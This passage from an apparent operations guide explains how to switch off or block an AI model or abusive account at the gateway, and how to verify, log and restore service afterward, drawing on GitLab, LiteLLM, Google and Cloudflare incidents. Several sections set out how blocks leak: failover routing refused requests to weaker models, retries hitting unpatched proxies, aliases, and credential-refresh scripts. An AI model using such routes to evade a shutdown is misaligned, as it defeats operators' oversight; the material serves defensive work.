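| Block the route to the provider | Stops those that need a new connection | Continue unless the operator closes open connections |
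| Remove a self-hosted model from routing | Stops those that pass through the gateway | Continue |
| Stop the serving processes | Stops all of them | Stop at once, or after a grace period |

Closing a connection to a hosted model stops the rest of the answer from reaching the user, but the provider's servers may keep generating it.

### What survives the switch

An operator who disables one entry in a model list may leave other ways to reach the same model.

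| What may survive | Why | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases and older versions | A rule against one name may not match another | Block every name and every affected version |
| Other regions | Each region may have its own settings | Repeat the change in each region |
| The same model on another cloud | It has a separate address and credential | Disable every route |
| Fine-tuned variants | They have their own names but may share the fault | Keep a record of which model each variant came from |
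| Batch and background jobs | The system accepted them before the block | Cancel them in the company's queue and at the provider |
| Cached answers | The cache replies without calling the model | Delete the answers the model produced |
| Open streams | The gateway checked them when they began | Close the connections |

Some aliases point to whichever version of a model is newest. *Model Fallbacks*, a guide from the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, uses names such as `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest`. A gateway rule that blocks one numbered version might not match a request for "latest", even if the provider would answer it with that version.

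A wildcard entry may also keep a model available after an operator deletes the model's own entry. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* explains that an entry such as `anthropic/*` can serve requests that name any Anthropic model.

The gateway may also keep old data in memory after a change. GitLab's *Operational runbook for quickly rotating instances* describes an incident in which engineers had to replace the running copies of its AI gateway for this reason. They did it by hand, adding a setting to the service in each region and moving traffic to the new copies. GitLab's hosting service has no restart command, so engineers have to deploy a "dummy" release instead, according to the company's *Incident Response*.

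### Draining connections or cutting them

An operator can drain a server by sending it no new requests and letting it finish the ones it has, or can cut its connections immediately.

Suppose an endpoint receives 1,000 requests a second, each answer takes 20 seconds, and one answer in 200 is harmful. At any moment, 20,000 answers are in progress, 100 of them harmful. Draining the endpoint blocks new requests but lets all 100 harmful answers finish. Cutting off the answers in progress stops those 100 but also interrupts 19,900 harmless ones.

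The company could also drain for a short time and then cut whatever remains. If requests arrive at a steady rate r and each answer takes L seconds, then after d seconds of draining the number still in progress is

r × (L − d)

With a 5-second drain, 15,000 answers remain to be cut, including 75 harmful ones, and the other 25 harmful answers finish.

Draining, or letting requests in progress finish, works well when answers are short and can do only limited harm. It works badly for long sessions, such as PayPal's voice calls or an agent that works for hours. Cutting requests off immediately is better when a single complete answer could be dangerous, though users will already have read the part that has streamed. After cutting off an agent, the operator also has to check for half-finished changes to files or accounts.

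### GitLab's runbook

GitLab's gateway has a configuration file that lists the default models for each feature. The file is part of the released software, so changing it normally requires a code change and a full deployment, which takes about 30 to 60 minutes. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a set of instructions for on-call engineers, describes an override that takes about 2 to 5 minutes. A model giving 5 harmful answers a second would give 9,000 to 18,000 before the normal change took effect, and 600 to 1,500 before the override did.

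The override still needs a deployment, but it reuses software that GitLab has already built:

1. The engineer opens Vault, GitLab's secret store, and edits a setting that matches features to models. Any feature left out keeps its default.
2. The engineer records the edit in a production change request.
3. The engineer turns on expedited deployments, finds the latest deployment pipeline (the automated job sequence that released the current version) and retries its deployment job. The gateway then loads the new setting.
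4. When the provider has recovered, the engineer turns off expedited deployments and removes the entries added in the first step. The next routine deployment restores the defaults.

In the third step, the engineer must check that the pipeline is the latest, because retrying an older one would deploy older software, which could undo security fixes.

The expedited method is faster but riskier, because it skips the gradual rollout that might reveal a mistake before it reaches everyone. GitLab's *Use expedited deployment strategy only for staging* recommends slower methods for production. Engineers also need access to Vault, which they get through an IT request, so a company copying this design should grant access before an emergency. The failover steps also need to be written down. According to GitLab's *Document provider failover strategy for Anthropic-on-Vertex to Anthropic*, two engineers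 searched the runbook for failover instructions during an incident in November 2024 and managed the switch only with "tribal knowledge".

The runbook is meant to keep features working when a provider has an outage. One example lists the same Claude model on Google's cloud, Amazon's cloud and Anthropic's own service. If Amazon's service fails, the engineer removes that entry and keeps the other two. To shut off a harmful model, the engineer would have to remove all three entries for every feature that used it.

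The override also changes only the defaults, so a customer who had selected the harmful model could presumably keep using it. GitLab had a similar problem when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), users who had selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat got errors until engineers deployed a fix that removed the model, though they could choose another in the meantime.

For a safety shutdown, the company would have to add steps for ending open streams, cancelling queued jobs, saving logs and confirming that the model no longer responds. It would also have to change the last step of GitLab's procedure, in which the next routine deployment restores the original model once someone removes the override. After a safety incident, a named person should have to approve the model's return.

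The replacement model also needs enough capacity. In a related runbook, GitLab warns that one of its two code-completion providers can accept at most 2.2 million input tokens a minute in each region, only about 40% of Europe's peak demand of roughly 5.4 million. The invented company should test whether its fallback model can handle 1,000 requests a second, and decide in advance which clients to serve first if it can't.

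A simpler design stores one override in the gateway's database. ZenBusiness' *Mitigating LLM Outages* describes a version called the "Big Red Button", which replaces the model for every text request the gateway receives. It is meant for outages, when almost any answer is better than none, so a company that wanted to use it for safety would need to add an option to refuse requests.

### When failover defeats the block

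Failover software usually cannot distinguish a deliberate block from an outage. The LiteLLM gateway, for example, tries the next model on the operator's list if a call still fails after a set number of retries. General fallbacks cover errors such as 429 and 500. Operators can also set a separate list for requests that a provider rejected under its content policy, and one of LiteLLM's examples sends these from Azure OpenAI to Anthropic.

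By default, any error on OpenRouter, including a moderation flag, can trigger a caller's fallback list. OpenRouter's example falls back from Claude Sonnet to MythoMax, a much smaller open-weight model. If one model refuses a request, a model with weaker safeguards may therefore answer it.

Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 looked like an outage to some callers. After three attempts, APIYI's customers received a 500 error from Amazon's service with the advice "Try your request again". If the invented company's software tried each request three times, it would make 3,000 failed calls a second before failing over. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that new requests "quietly fell back" to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

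Whether rerouting blocked requests is a problem depends on why they were blocked. A company that has switched off a faulty model may want ordinary questions to go to another one, but rerouting an abusive user's requests would let that user continue on a different model. The gateway should therefore check its list of blocked users before it chooses a model, so that their requests never reach the failover software.

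Anthropic treats refusals and outages differently. When its classifiers refuse a request, the response carries a success code, so software that looks only for errors won't reroute the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says customers can choose to have another Claude model retry refused requests. In the default mode, Anthropic picks the model according to the type of harm, and for some types the refusal stands. Rate limits and server errors don't trigger this kind of fallback.

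A fallback model can complicate an emergency block. If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the fallback model continues from the text already produced. Later requests in the conversation then usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. An operator who switches off only the first model may therefore leave the conversation running on the second.

### Marking a deliberate block

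LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a clearer response to the withdrawal. The gateway disabled the model on both its Anthropic and Amazon routes and stopped using it as a fallback. Callers received a 410 ("Gone") error and a message that the model "has been deactivated".

A 410 normally signals permanent removal, but Fable 5 returned after 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). If software deletes a model from its list after a 410, someone would have to add it back. A 403 is a better choice if the company expects to restore the model.

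Neither code helps if the failover software reroutes after every error. The company can add a marker of its own to the 403 response:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "type": "deliberate_block",
    "message": "This model is switched off.",
    "reroute": false,
    "incident": "INC-0042"
  }
}
```

These field names are invented, so the company would have to program its gateway to return the error to the caller whenever `reroute` is false. The company would need the same rule in the product's code, which may fail over to a different provider on its own.

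LiteLLM's `disable_fallbacks` setting applies to a single request or to every request sent with one of the gateway's keys. In an emergency, the operator should set it on the key, because an abusive caller can leave it out of a request.

LiteLLM also checks each fallback model against the caller's key and skips any the key doesn't allow. Operators can therefore keep failover from restoring service to a caller by removing the key's access to every model. Operators can turn this check off, earlier releases didn't have it, and it doesn't apply to requests without a key. LiteLLM's spending logs record the model each caller requested and the number of fallback attempts, so operators can look for requests that were rerouted after the block.

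### What providers document

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, based on documentation from four providers. One is an off-switch, which Ansari defines as documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari finds all four providers offer this only in part.

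| Provider | Documented procedures |
|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | Retires models with notice and help in moving to another |
| Anthropic | Can slow, then suspend, then terminate a customer's access |
| OpenAI | Announces retirements by email and on a web page, with time to move |
| Google Vertex AI | Has standard retirement procedures, and can revoke access to designated advanced models |

Retirement procedures are a poor guide to emergencies because they give customers time to prepare. Ansari cites no procedure for closing a whole platform and gives no figures for how quickly a suspension takes effect.

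Ansari still rates the off-switch "currently deployable", which means that a commercial basis for it exists, but the rating applies only to ordinary users and cooperative deployers. The off-switch is inadequate against a government that runs models on its own servers, or a highly capable person who retrains a model to remove its built-in controls. A provider that hosts the retrained model can still suspend the account. Ansari assigned all twenty ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five.

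A model sold through a cloud provider is subject to the provider's rules as well as the developer's. For example, Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. A deployer that buys a model this way should read both companies' terms to see who can suspend it and on what grounds.

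## What is lost by acting below the application

The controls described so far all work from outside the product's code, so they keep working when that code is faulty, or when an intruder has taken it over and could switch off a block inside it. Operators can also apply them without waiting for a software release. One rule can cover several products. If the invented company sold an email-drafting tool as well as its support assistant, a single entry in the gateway's deny list would block the abusive account from both.

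The cost is precision, because much of the information about what a user is doing never leaves the product.

### Losing the context of a request

Suppose many accounts are abusing the assistant's feature for reading uploaded documents. The feature produces 40 of the 1,000 requests a second, including the 5 harmful ones. The product's code records which feature each person is using, but the gateway receives only a prompt, a model name and the user's identity. An operator who can't identify the feature's requests at the gateway may have to refuse all 1,000. Switching off the feature in the application would interrupt only 35 harmless requests a second.

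Harmless work can also look like abuse. A client's fraud team might paste in phishing emails and ask the assistant to explain how they work. The product may have a record of that team's job, but a gateway rule that searches for phishing text would still block the requests.

The company can have the product attach a feature name to every request, so the gateway can refuse requests from just one feature. This works for ordinary misuse, but an intruder who controls the product can attach any name.

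### Half-finished tasks

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of model requests and actions. Suppose an agent replaces a faulty item in four steps: it cancels the order, refunds the customer, places a new order and emails a confirmation. If a block takes effect after the second step, the customer has a refund but no replacement and no explanation. If 200 of these tasks were in progress, spread evenly across the four steps, about 150 would have completed at least one step. Staff would have to finish or undo each of those.

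An agent may also take one more action after the block. A model acts by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to run a command or edit a file, for example. According to Anthropic, if a connection drops partway through a response, Claude Code keeps what the model has finished, runs any completed tool calls and continues from their results. Closing the connection may therefore not prevent an action the model has already chosen, though blocking new requests would keep it from choosing another.

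Claude Code doesn't resend the interrupted request, because that could run the same tool calls twice. Replaying a partly delivered stream can likewise duplicate side effects, according to the documentation for redress, a retry library. In the example, a customer might get two refunds. The company can avoid this by giving each action a unique number and having the payment system ignore any number it has already processed. The product should also record completed actions outside the conversation, so staff can see where each task stopped.

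Cutting off the model leaves the agent's other credentials in place. If the agent holds a token for a client's email system, revoking the model provider's API key doesn't cancel that token. A script the agent started earlier can keep sending messages, and failover to another model could let the agent resume with all its tools. When the harm comes from the agent's actions, the operator should usually revoke the tool's credential first and then block the model.

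### Feature flags, tool permissions and output filters

Controls inside the application can be more selective. A feature flag turns one feature on or off without a new release, a tool permission determines which actions an agent may take, and an output filter checks each answer before the user sees it.

| Control | Use it first when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | The harm comes from one known feature | Someone has to have built the flag, and an intruder in the product can ignore it |
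| Tool permission | The harm comes from what the agent does | It doesn't stop harmful text |
| Output filter | The harmful text is easy to recognise and most users are innocent | It misses some harmful answers and stops some harmless ones |
| Block below the application | The product is compromised, several products are affected or nobody knows the cause | It interrupts more innocent work |

A tool permission is most reliable when the tool's own system enforces it. If the company only removes "send email" from the list of tools it shows the model, a program that holds the email token can still send messages.

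Filters involve a trade-off even when they work well. In the example, a filter that catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly stops 1% of the others would let through one harmful answer every four seconds and stop about ten harmless ones a second.

The company can also use these controls in sequence. If no flag exists for the upload feature, the engineer on call can block the model at the gateway while the product team writes one, then lift the block once the flag works. If a tested flag exists and the product is sound, the engineer has little reason to start at the gateway.

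### How client software reacts to a refusal

A program whose request is refused may give up, try again or ask its user to sign in, depending largely on the status code it receives. The table compares four codes, using the default retry settings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's Python libraries for calling their models.

| Code | Meaning | Automatic retries | Suitable use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
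| 401 | The credential is missing, wrong or revoked | None | A revoked key |
| 403 | The caller doesn't have permission | None | A deliberate block |
| 429 | The caller has sent or spent too much | Two | A temporary rate limit |
| 503 | The service is unavailable or overloaded | Two | A real outage |

OpenAI's library retries connection errors, HTTP 408, 409 and 429, and all codes from 500 upwards, according to its documentation. Anthropic's library retries the same codes, according to a February 2026 copy of its code on Supermodel Tools, and Anthropic gives the default as two retries. Anthropic reports an overload as a 529 instead of a 503, but its library retries both.

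If every attempt fails, r new requests a second with k retries each become

r × (1 + k)

Switching off the endpoint with a 503 would therefore turn 1,000 requests a second into 3,000, while a 403 would leave them at 1,000. The extra requests would arrive quickly, since a copy of OpenAI's settings on GeneNetwork shows a first retry delay of half a second and a maximum of eight seconds.

Several layers of software may each retry a request. A user on a LlamaIndex forum noticed that a framework and OpenAI's library were each making three attempts, for a total of nine. With nine attempts per request, the company's gateway would have to refuse 9,000 requests a second, about four times the highest load in PayPal's benchmark. Gateways can also retry, and documentation on Mintlify for the Portkey gateway gives a maximum of five attempts.

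Retries also weaken a block that hasn't reached every server. If nine of the gateway's ten proxies refuse the abusive account and each attempt reaches a random proxy, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Two retries raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times, which would raise the chance to about 69%. Returning a 403 normally prevents these retries, but an abuser can write a program that retries after any error.

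A script that supplies Claude Code's credentials can also undo the advantage of a 401 or 403, because Claude Code responds to either code by running the script again and retrying with whatever credentials it returns. A company that revokes a key should therefore make sure that no such script gives the same user a new one.

A server can send a Retry-After header that specifies how long the client should wait before retrying. But Anthropic's library follows it only for waits of up to 60 seconds, according to the code on Supermodel Tools. If the gateway specifies ten minutes, the library uses its own short delay instead.

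Another header, `x-should-retry`, can stop retries altogether. Temporal's *Retry policy from HTTP responses* describes helper code in which this header overrides the status code, and a guide on Mintlify shows that OpenAI's Ruby library supports it too. After testing the header with the libraries its products use, the company could set it to `false` on every deliberate refusal.

OpenAI also returns 429 errors for exhausted credit and spending limits, and its *Error codes* warns that retrying won't restore access in those cases. For most spending limits that customers set themselves, Anthropic returns a 400, which its library doesn't retry.

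A surge of retries can prolong an outage. If a customer's traffic jumps suddenly, OpenAI may return a 503 error labelled "Slow Down" and ask the customer to go back to the original rate, hold it steady for at least 15 minutes and then increase it gradually.

The product should also avoid passing the provider's error codes to the browser. If it forwards a 401 from a revoked API key, the browser application may treat the error as an expired session and send every user to the sign-in page. Signing in again won't help, because it doesn't restore the company's key.

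### What users see when the model stops

The product should turn a refusal into a short message that people can act on, such as "The assistant is unavailable. We have refunded your order but have not placed the replacement. Please call us for help." The product needs its record of completed actions to write the second sentence. It should store the rest of the message in advance, since the model won't be available to write it.

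An old cached answer is a poor substitute because the user may not realise it is out of date. If a smaller fallback model takes over, the product should tell users and turn off any tasks the company hasn't tested with that model. A blocked user needs a different message explaining how to appeal.

Suddenly losing the assistant is worst for people who have no alternative. A blind customer may rely on it to read letters aloud, and someone else may be asking it about a dangerous fault in a gas heater. If one innocent question in 10,000 is urgent, a ten-minute shutdown would leave about 60 urgent questions unanswered. The fallback message should therefore include a phone number that staff answer and, where lives may be at risk, the number for the emergency services.

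The harm can also spread to companies further down the chain. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, the ticketing software company Ventrata warned that some checkout orders and payments might fail (*Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025). Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists identity verification among the affected services, so Persona's customers may have been unable to verify new users even if their own systems were working.

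*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown of the AI tools they use. For the invented company's clients, the plan might be extra phone staff, a paper form or a contract with a second supplier.

### Google's policy checker

The June 2025 outage began in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google's APIs is authorized and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced on Ventrata's page, engineers added a quota check on May 29 and released the code region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release. The code had no proper error handling and no feature flag.

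At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the system and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control, the policy checker, crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again in every region. Without it, many API requests failed with 503 errors.

During a Google Cloud outage, Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar, Spotify and some Cloudflare services had problems, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). BTW Media's *One policy every region* adds that the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. However, customers had trouble making new API requests.

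Google had built a "red button" to turn off the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. But in the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

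Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. Google's first account, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gives three hours, with every region except us-central1 recovering after about two. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) gives 7 hours and 27 minutes, the time until Google marked the incident resolved on its status page. Some products took longer to recover than Service Control.

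The outage also took down the system that Google uses to report outages, so its first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers' own monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. The invented company should keep its status page and its monitoring on systems that don't depend on the gateway or the model provider.

Google promised to roll out policy data in stages and to redesign Service Control so that API requests could continue when a check failed. That is sensible for quota checks, but letting requests through when a permission check fails could give callers access to data they have no right to see.

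### Cloudflare's kill switch

On December 5, 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They began increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they decided to turn it off.

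The first change was rolling out gradually. The second used a kill switch and went through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. Cloudflare had successfully used the kill switch on misbehaving rules before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules.

The kill switch correctly skipped the test rules, but later code still tried to read their results and stopped with an error because there were none. This bug had gone unnoticed for years. Affected websites then returned a 500 error for almost every request.

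The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who used an older version of Cloudflare's proxy with a standard set of firewall rules, and who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The newer proxy, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, did not fail. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that the tool had reached its own size limit and that turning it off triggered the failure.

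Cloudflare's staff had followed the standard procedure, so a written procedure alone would not have prevented this. A company needs to test its switch on every kind of rule it might have to disable, including rules that trigger other rules.

A company can also apply an emergency rule in stages. Suppose the invented company first loads a block on one of its ten proxies, checks for errors for 30 seconds and then loads it on the other nine. The delay lets through about 135 more harmful requests, far fewer than the 3,000 that arrive while the company takes ten minutes to decide, but a faulty rule would at first disrupt only a tenth of the traffic. The delay is worthwhile unless a single answer could do serious harm.

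Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out plans to introduce settings in stages, as the company already did with software. It also reports that during this outage and a longer one on November 18, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from reaching tools they needed for the repair. In November, some customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. The invented company should make sure its engineers can still sign in to the gateway's controls when the gateway is refusing every request.

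### Failing closed or failing open

In both outages, a fault in a system that checked requests stopped legitimate traffic. Letting every request through would also have had drawbacks. Cloudflare's customers might have stayed online, but without firewall protection just as attackers were learning about the React vulnerability.

The comparison works like the one for blocking an account on uncertain evidence, with the fraction of requests that are harmful, f, in place of the probability that the harm is real. If h is the harm from serving one such request and c the cost of refusing an innocent one, failing closed does less damage when

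h / c > (1 − f) / f

In the example, f is 0.5%, so failing closed is justified only if a harmful answer is at least 199 times as bad as refusing an innocent request. A spam message probably isn't that bad, but working instructions for a weapon would be far above the threshold. This calculation applies only if abusers don't notice that the check is down. If they do, f will rise and failing open will become more dangerous.

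According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on February 27, 2026 disrupted the safety filtering service behind all its Gemini models. The filter in effect failed closed, and customers of Vertex AI, Google's service for renting models, had higher rates of 429 and 503 errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. If a similar filter at the invented company had failed open for that long, it could have let through 35,400 harmful requests.

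Different checks can fail in different ways, as they do in PayPal's gateway. The invented company could refuse requests when it can't verify the user's identity, but allow them when it can't count the user's spending. For the list of blocked accounts, it could keep using the last valid copy, as PayPal's gateway does when new rules fail to load. Cloudflare's plan for corrupted settings also includes the option of using the last valid copy.

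### Whether a kill switch is enough

President Trump hinted in September 2026 that the government would "always have something to stop" dangerous AI systems, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026). Bill Gates told NBC that month, "It's not enough to have a kill switch", according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). He considered people's use of AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism a more immediate concern.

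Misuse of that kind is hard to stop with a switch because the operator has to notice it first and can't take back an answer that someone has already copied. Jane Smith (2026) favours containment in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. For an agent, this could mean giving it few tools, short-lived credentials and no open route to the internet, to limit the damage it can do before anyone reacts.

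These are good reasons to build other safeguards, but a switch is still useful because a contained agent can misuse the tools it has, and someone then has to stop it. Google's red button turned off the faulty check within 40 minutes, and Cloudflare's kill switch had helped in earlier incidents. Many of the controls a company needs for containment, such as separate credentials for each client and rules about where programs can connect, also make an emergency block narrower.

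In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. A company can settle these questions for its own systems with a decision tree and a list of people who may act. The questions are harder to settle for a government switch, because officials may not know which hospitals, shops or payment systems rely on a model.

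Operators also have to find an agent before they can stop it. McEachran describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress on September 15, 2026, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that agents are already running in networks where nobody can see them or verify who built them.

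## Checking the block, restoring service and rehearsing

Once the invented company has added the abusive account to its gateway's deny list, it has to show that the block works. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to decide, before ordering a shutdown, how they will verify it. The AI Kill Switch Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, would require the Department of Homeland Security to use an audit, operating records, an inspection or another forensic review to check that a company had obeyed an order, rather than rely on the company's confirmation alone.

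### Testing with the blocked identity

The most direct way to test the block is to send requests as the blocked account. The company's token service can issue a short-lived token that names the account and marks each request as a test. Staff could misuse such a token to impersonate a customer, so a second person should approve it.

If the company instead blocked the person at the identity provider, it should test with a token issued before the block rather than a new one, because the person may still hold an old token. The company can sign in to a test account, disable the account in the same way and check whether its old token still works.

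Each test request should contain a harmless prompt with a unique phrase that staff can find in the logs. The table lists tests for the example.

| Test | Expected result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked account, through every gateway server in every region | 403 error | A server still has the old rules |
| Blocked account, asking for the fallback model and each alias | 403 error | The rule covers only one model or name |
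| Blocked account, through the overnight job queue | The job doesn't run | The queue sends requests under its own identity |
| Direct connection to the provider from a client's pod | No connection | Traffic can bypass the gateway |
| A colleague at the same client | A normal answer | The block is too broad |
| A test account at another client | A normal answer | The service is down for everyone |

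The last test matters because a general outage would make every block appear to work.

As with a revoked key, one refused request doesn't show that the block works everywhere, because some servers may still have the old rule. The company can check for this at its own gateway by testing each of the ten proxies at that proxy's address.

The company can't usually address a provider's servers individually, so it has to send many requests. If n requests all fail, the calculation used earlier for revoked keys gives an upper limit, p, on the share that could still succeed:

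p ≈ 3 / n

After 600 refusals in a row, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of requests still succeed. At 5 requests a second, a success rate just under 0.5% could still let one through about every 40 seconds.

The estimate also covers only the test period, so testing should continue beyond the longest known delay. That means at least 30 minutes for the older Google keys that Leon tested and several hours for Azure keys.

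Fixes to the model also need repeated tests, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore advises testing a fix across varied inputs and monitoring it for a set period.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the provider's records

The provider's usage records can reveal routes that nobody thought to test. With the abusive account blocked, the gateway should forward 995 requests a second, or 597,000 in ten minutes. If the provider counted 600,000, the extra 3,000 would match the abusive account's usual traffic, which may be arriving by another route.

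But a three-second difference between the two systems' clocks could also explain almost all of that gap. Over ten hours, the abuse would add 180,000 requests, while the clock difference would still add only about 3,000. Matching request IDs is faster, if the provider records them. Retries by the gateway can also inflate the provider's count.

The gateway's log should show the blocked account's refused requests. If they suddenly stop, the abuser may have given up or moved to another account, so investigators should look for similar prompts elsewhere.

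### What evidence to keep

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework lists the records that investigators need, and the table adapts that list to the example.

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| User's prompt and the product's standing instructions | Shows what the model received |
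| Raw output | Preserves an answer that the model may not produce again |
| Tool calls and retrieved documents | Shows what an agent did and what it read |
| User's identity and session ID | Connects one person's requests across several systems |
| Model name and version | Shows which model answered |
| Token count and response time | Can reveal bulk use |
| Versions of the gateway's rules, with times | Explains why a request got through |
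| Each emergency action, with its time and author | Separates the effects of the response from those of the abuse |

If the company trains models on users' conversations, it should also record which conversations it used. Otherwise, it may not know whether the abusive account's prompts have entered a training set.

The coalition advises making forensic copies before containing an incident, while Microsoft advises containing the harm first and investigating in parallel. Microsoft's order is better for the abusive account, because the abuse would continue during the copying. The log already holds most of the evidence, and blocking the account doesn't erase it. Copying first makes more sense when containment means resetting an agent's memory or shutting down a server, which could destroy the only record.

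This depends on the company having kept the log. In a talk listed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations of AI agents fail if nobody recorded beforehand the information needed to reconstruct events. Saul recommends making a reference card that matches each question an investigator might ask to a log and a search command, and having analysts practise retrieving the evidence.

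### Balancing evidence and privacy

People paste medical details, contracts and passwords into assistants. If the company logged every request at 1,000 requests a second, it would store the text of 86.4 million a day, nearly all of them harmless. Microsoft acknowledges that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users but leave investigators with less evidence. Microsoft tells companies to settle this conflict before an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says companies should keep prompts and outputs but treat the logs as archives of sensitive data.

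The invented company could keep full text for 14 days and the other records for 90. It could keep a suspected account's text for longer without extending the 14-day limit for everyone else. It could encrypt the archive, require two people to approve access and log every search.

How long to keep conversation text depends on how long abuse usually goes unnoticed. For a general support assistant, 14 days seems a reasonable compromise if the company usually detects abuse within a week. With that limit, if the company discovered on day 20 that an account had been abusive from the start, it would already have lost the first six days of text. Keeping everything for a year would avoid that, but it would also expose a year of customers' conversations to theft.

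The archive may also contain violent or exploitative material, which Microsoft notes can affect investigators psychologically. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks. An AI tool can reduce how much investigators have to read, but an attacker may have planted instructions for it in the logs, so the coalition suggests running the tool in an isolated environment.

### Restoring service in steps

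Microsoft divides the response to an AI incident into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known harmful inputs or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it extends those measures to related cases. It then fixes the cause, which may take weeks. Each stage has conditions for starting and finishing, followed by a period of monitoring.

To restore a service after a shutdown, the invented company could follow this sequence:

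1. Remove the cause, and test the fix with the original prompts and variations of them.
2. Issue new credentials if anyone may have copied the old ones.
3. Send a small share of traffic to the restored service.
4. Watch agreed measures for a set time.
5. Increase the share in steps, watching again after each one.
6. Remove the emergency rules by a set date.

Suppose an update to the hosted model made one answer in 200 harmful. The company switched the model off for two hours, and the provider has now fixed it. The fallback model is answering users' questions, while background jobs wait in a queue.

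The company restores each client's service all at once, so that no conversation switches back and forth between models. Software checks every answer, and a person confirms any suspected harm. Before the faulty update, the model gave about one harmful answer per million. The table's figures are illustrative.

| Share of traffic | Requests a second | Watch period | Harmful answers that trigger a reversal | Other reason to reverse |
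|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 clients) | 10 | 30 minutes | 1 | A blocked account gets an answer |
| 10% (20 clients) | 100 | 1 hour | 3 | More than 1% of permitted requests get a 403 |
| 50% (100 clients) | 500 | 4 hours | 16 | More than 1% of requests get a 429 or 503 |
| 100% (200 clients) | 1,000 | 24 hours | 115 | The job queue stops shrinking for 15 minutes |

Conditions from earlier steps still apply. If harmful answers reach the limit, the company moves every client back to the fallback. If the problem is capacity, it can return to the previous step.

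The limits rise because even a healthy model would produce more harmful answers during the longer, busier steps, about 7 during the 50% step and 86 during the last. At each step, a healthy model has a less than 2% chance of reaching the limit.

If the fix had done nothing, the first step would produce about 90 harmful answers in 30 minutes, so the company would notice quickly. If the fix had removed 99% of the fault, the first step would produce an average of 0.9, with a 41% chance of none at all. The second step would produce about 18, so the company would probably reach the limit of three within about ten minutes.

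### Allowing for queued work

The company also needs a plan for the queue. If background jobs make up 50 of the 1,000 requests a second, 360,000 will be waiting after two hours. More will join while the company restores its clients in steps, and if it holds the old jobs until the last clients return, the total will reach about 970,000.

Let Q be the number of waiting jobs, C the number of requests the model can handle each second and λ the rate of new requests. The time needed to clear the queue is

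Q / (C − λ)

If the model can handle 1,200 requests a second and receives 1,000 new ones, it can process 200 queued jobs a second and will clear the queue in about 80 minutes. Automatic retries use some of that capacity, so the company should count them in λ. It should also delete jobs that nobody needs any more and check the rest against the deny list.

A surge can slow recovery even after the original fault is gone. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, describe a failure in a storage system that many Cloudflare products depended on. When the storage began to recover, so many services reloaded their data at once that they ran into rate limits and errors continued. Cloudflare planned tools to bring services back gradually, starting with those that others needed most.

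The same outage prevented Cloudflare's access product from updating its user records, and some customers may have had to resend the changes. A company recovering from a similar fault should check that any account it disabled during the outage is still blocked.

### Removing the emergency rules

If people forget to remove emergency rules, a low rate limit may slow a client months later, and a loosened check may leave a security gap. During the 2025 outage, Cloudflare switched off some calls in its system for distinguishing people from bots. Visitors could then reach websites, but an attacker might have reused a valid token.

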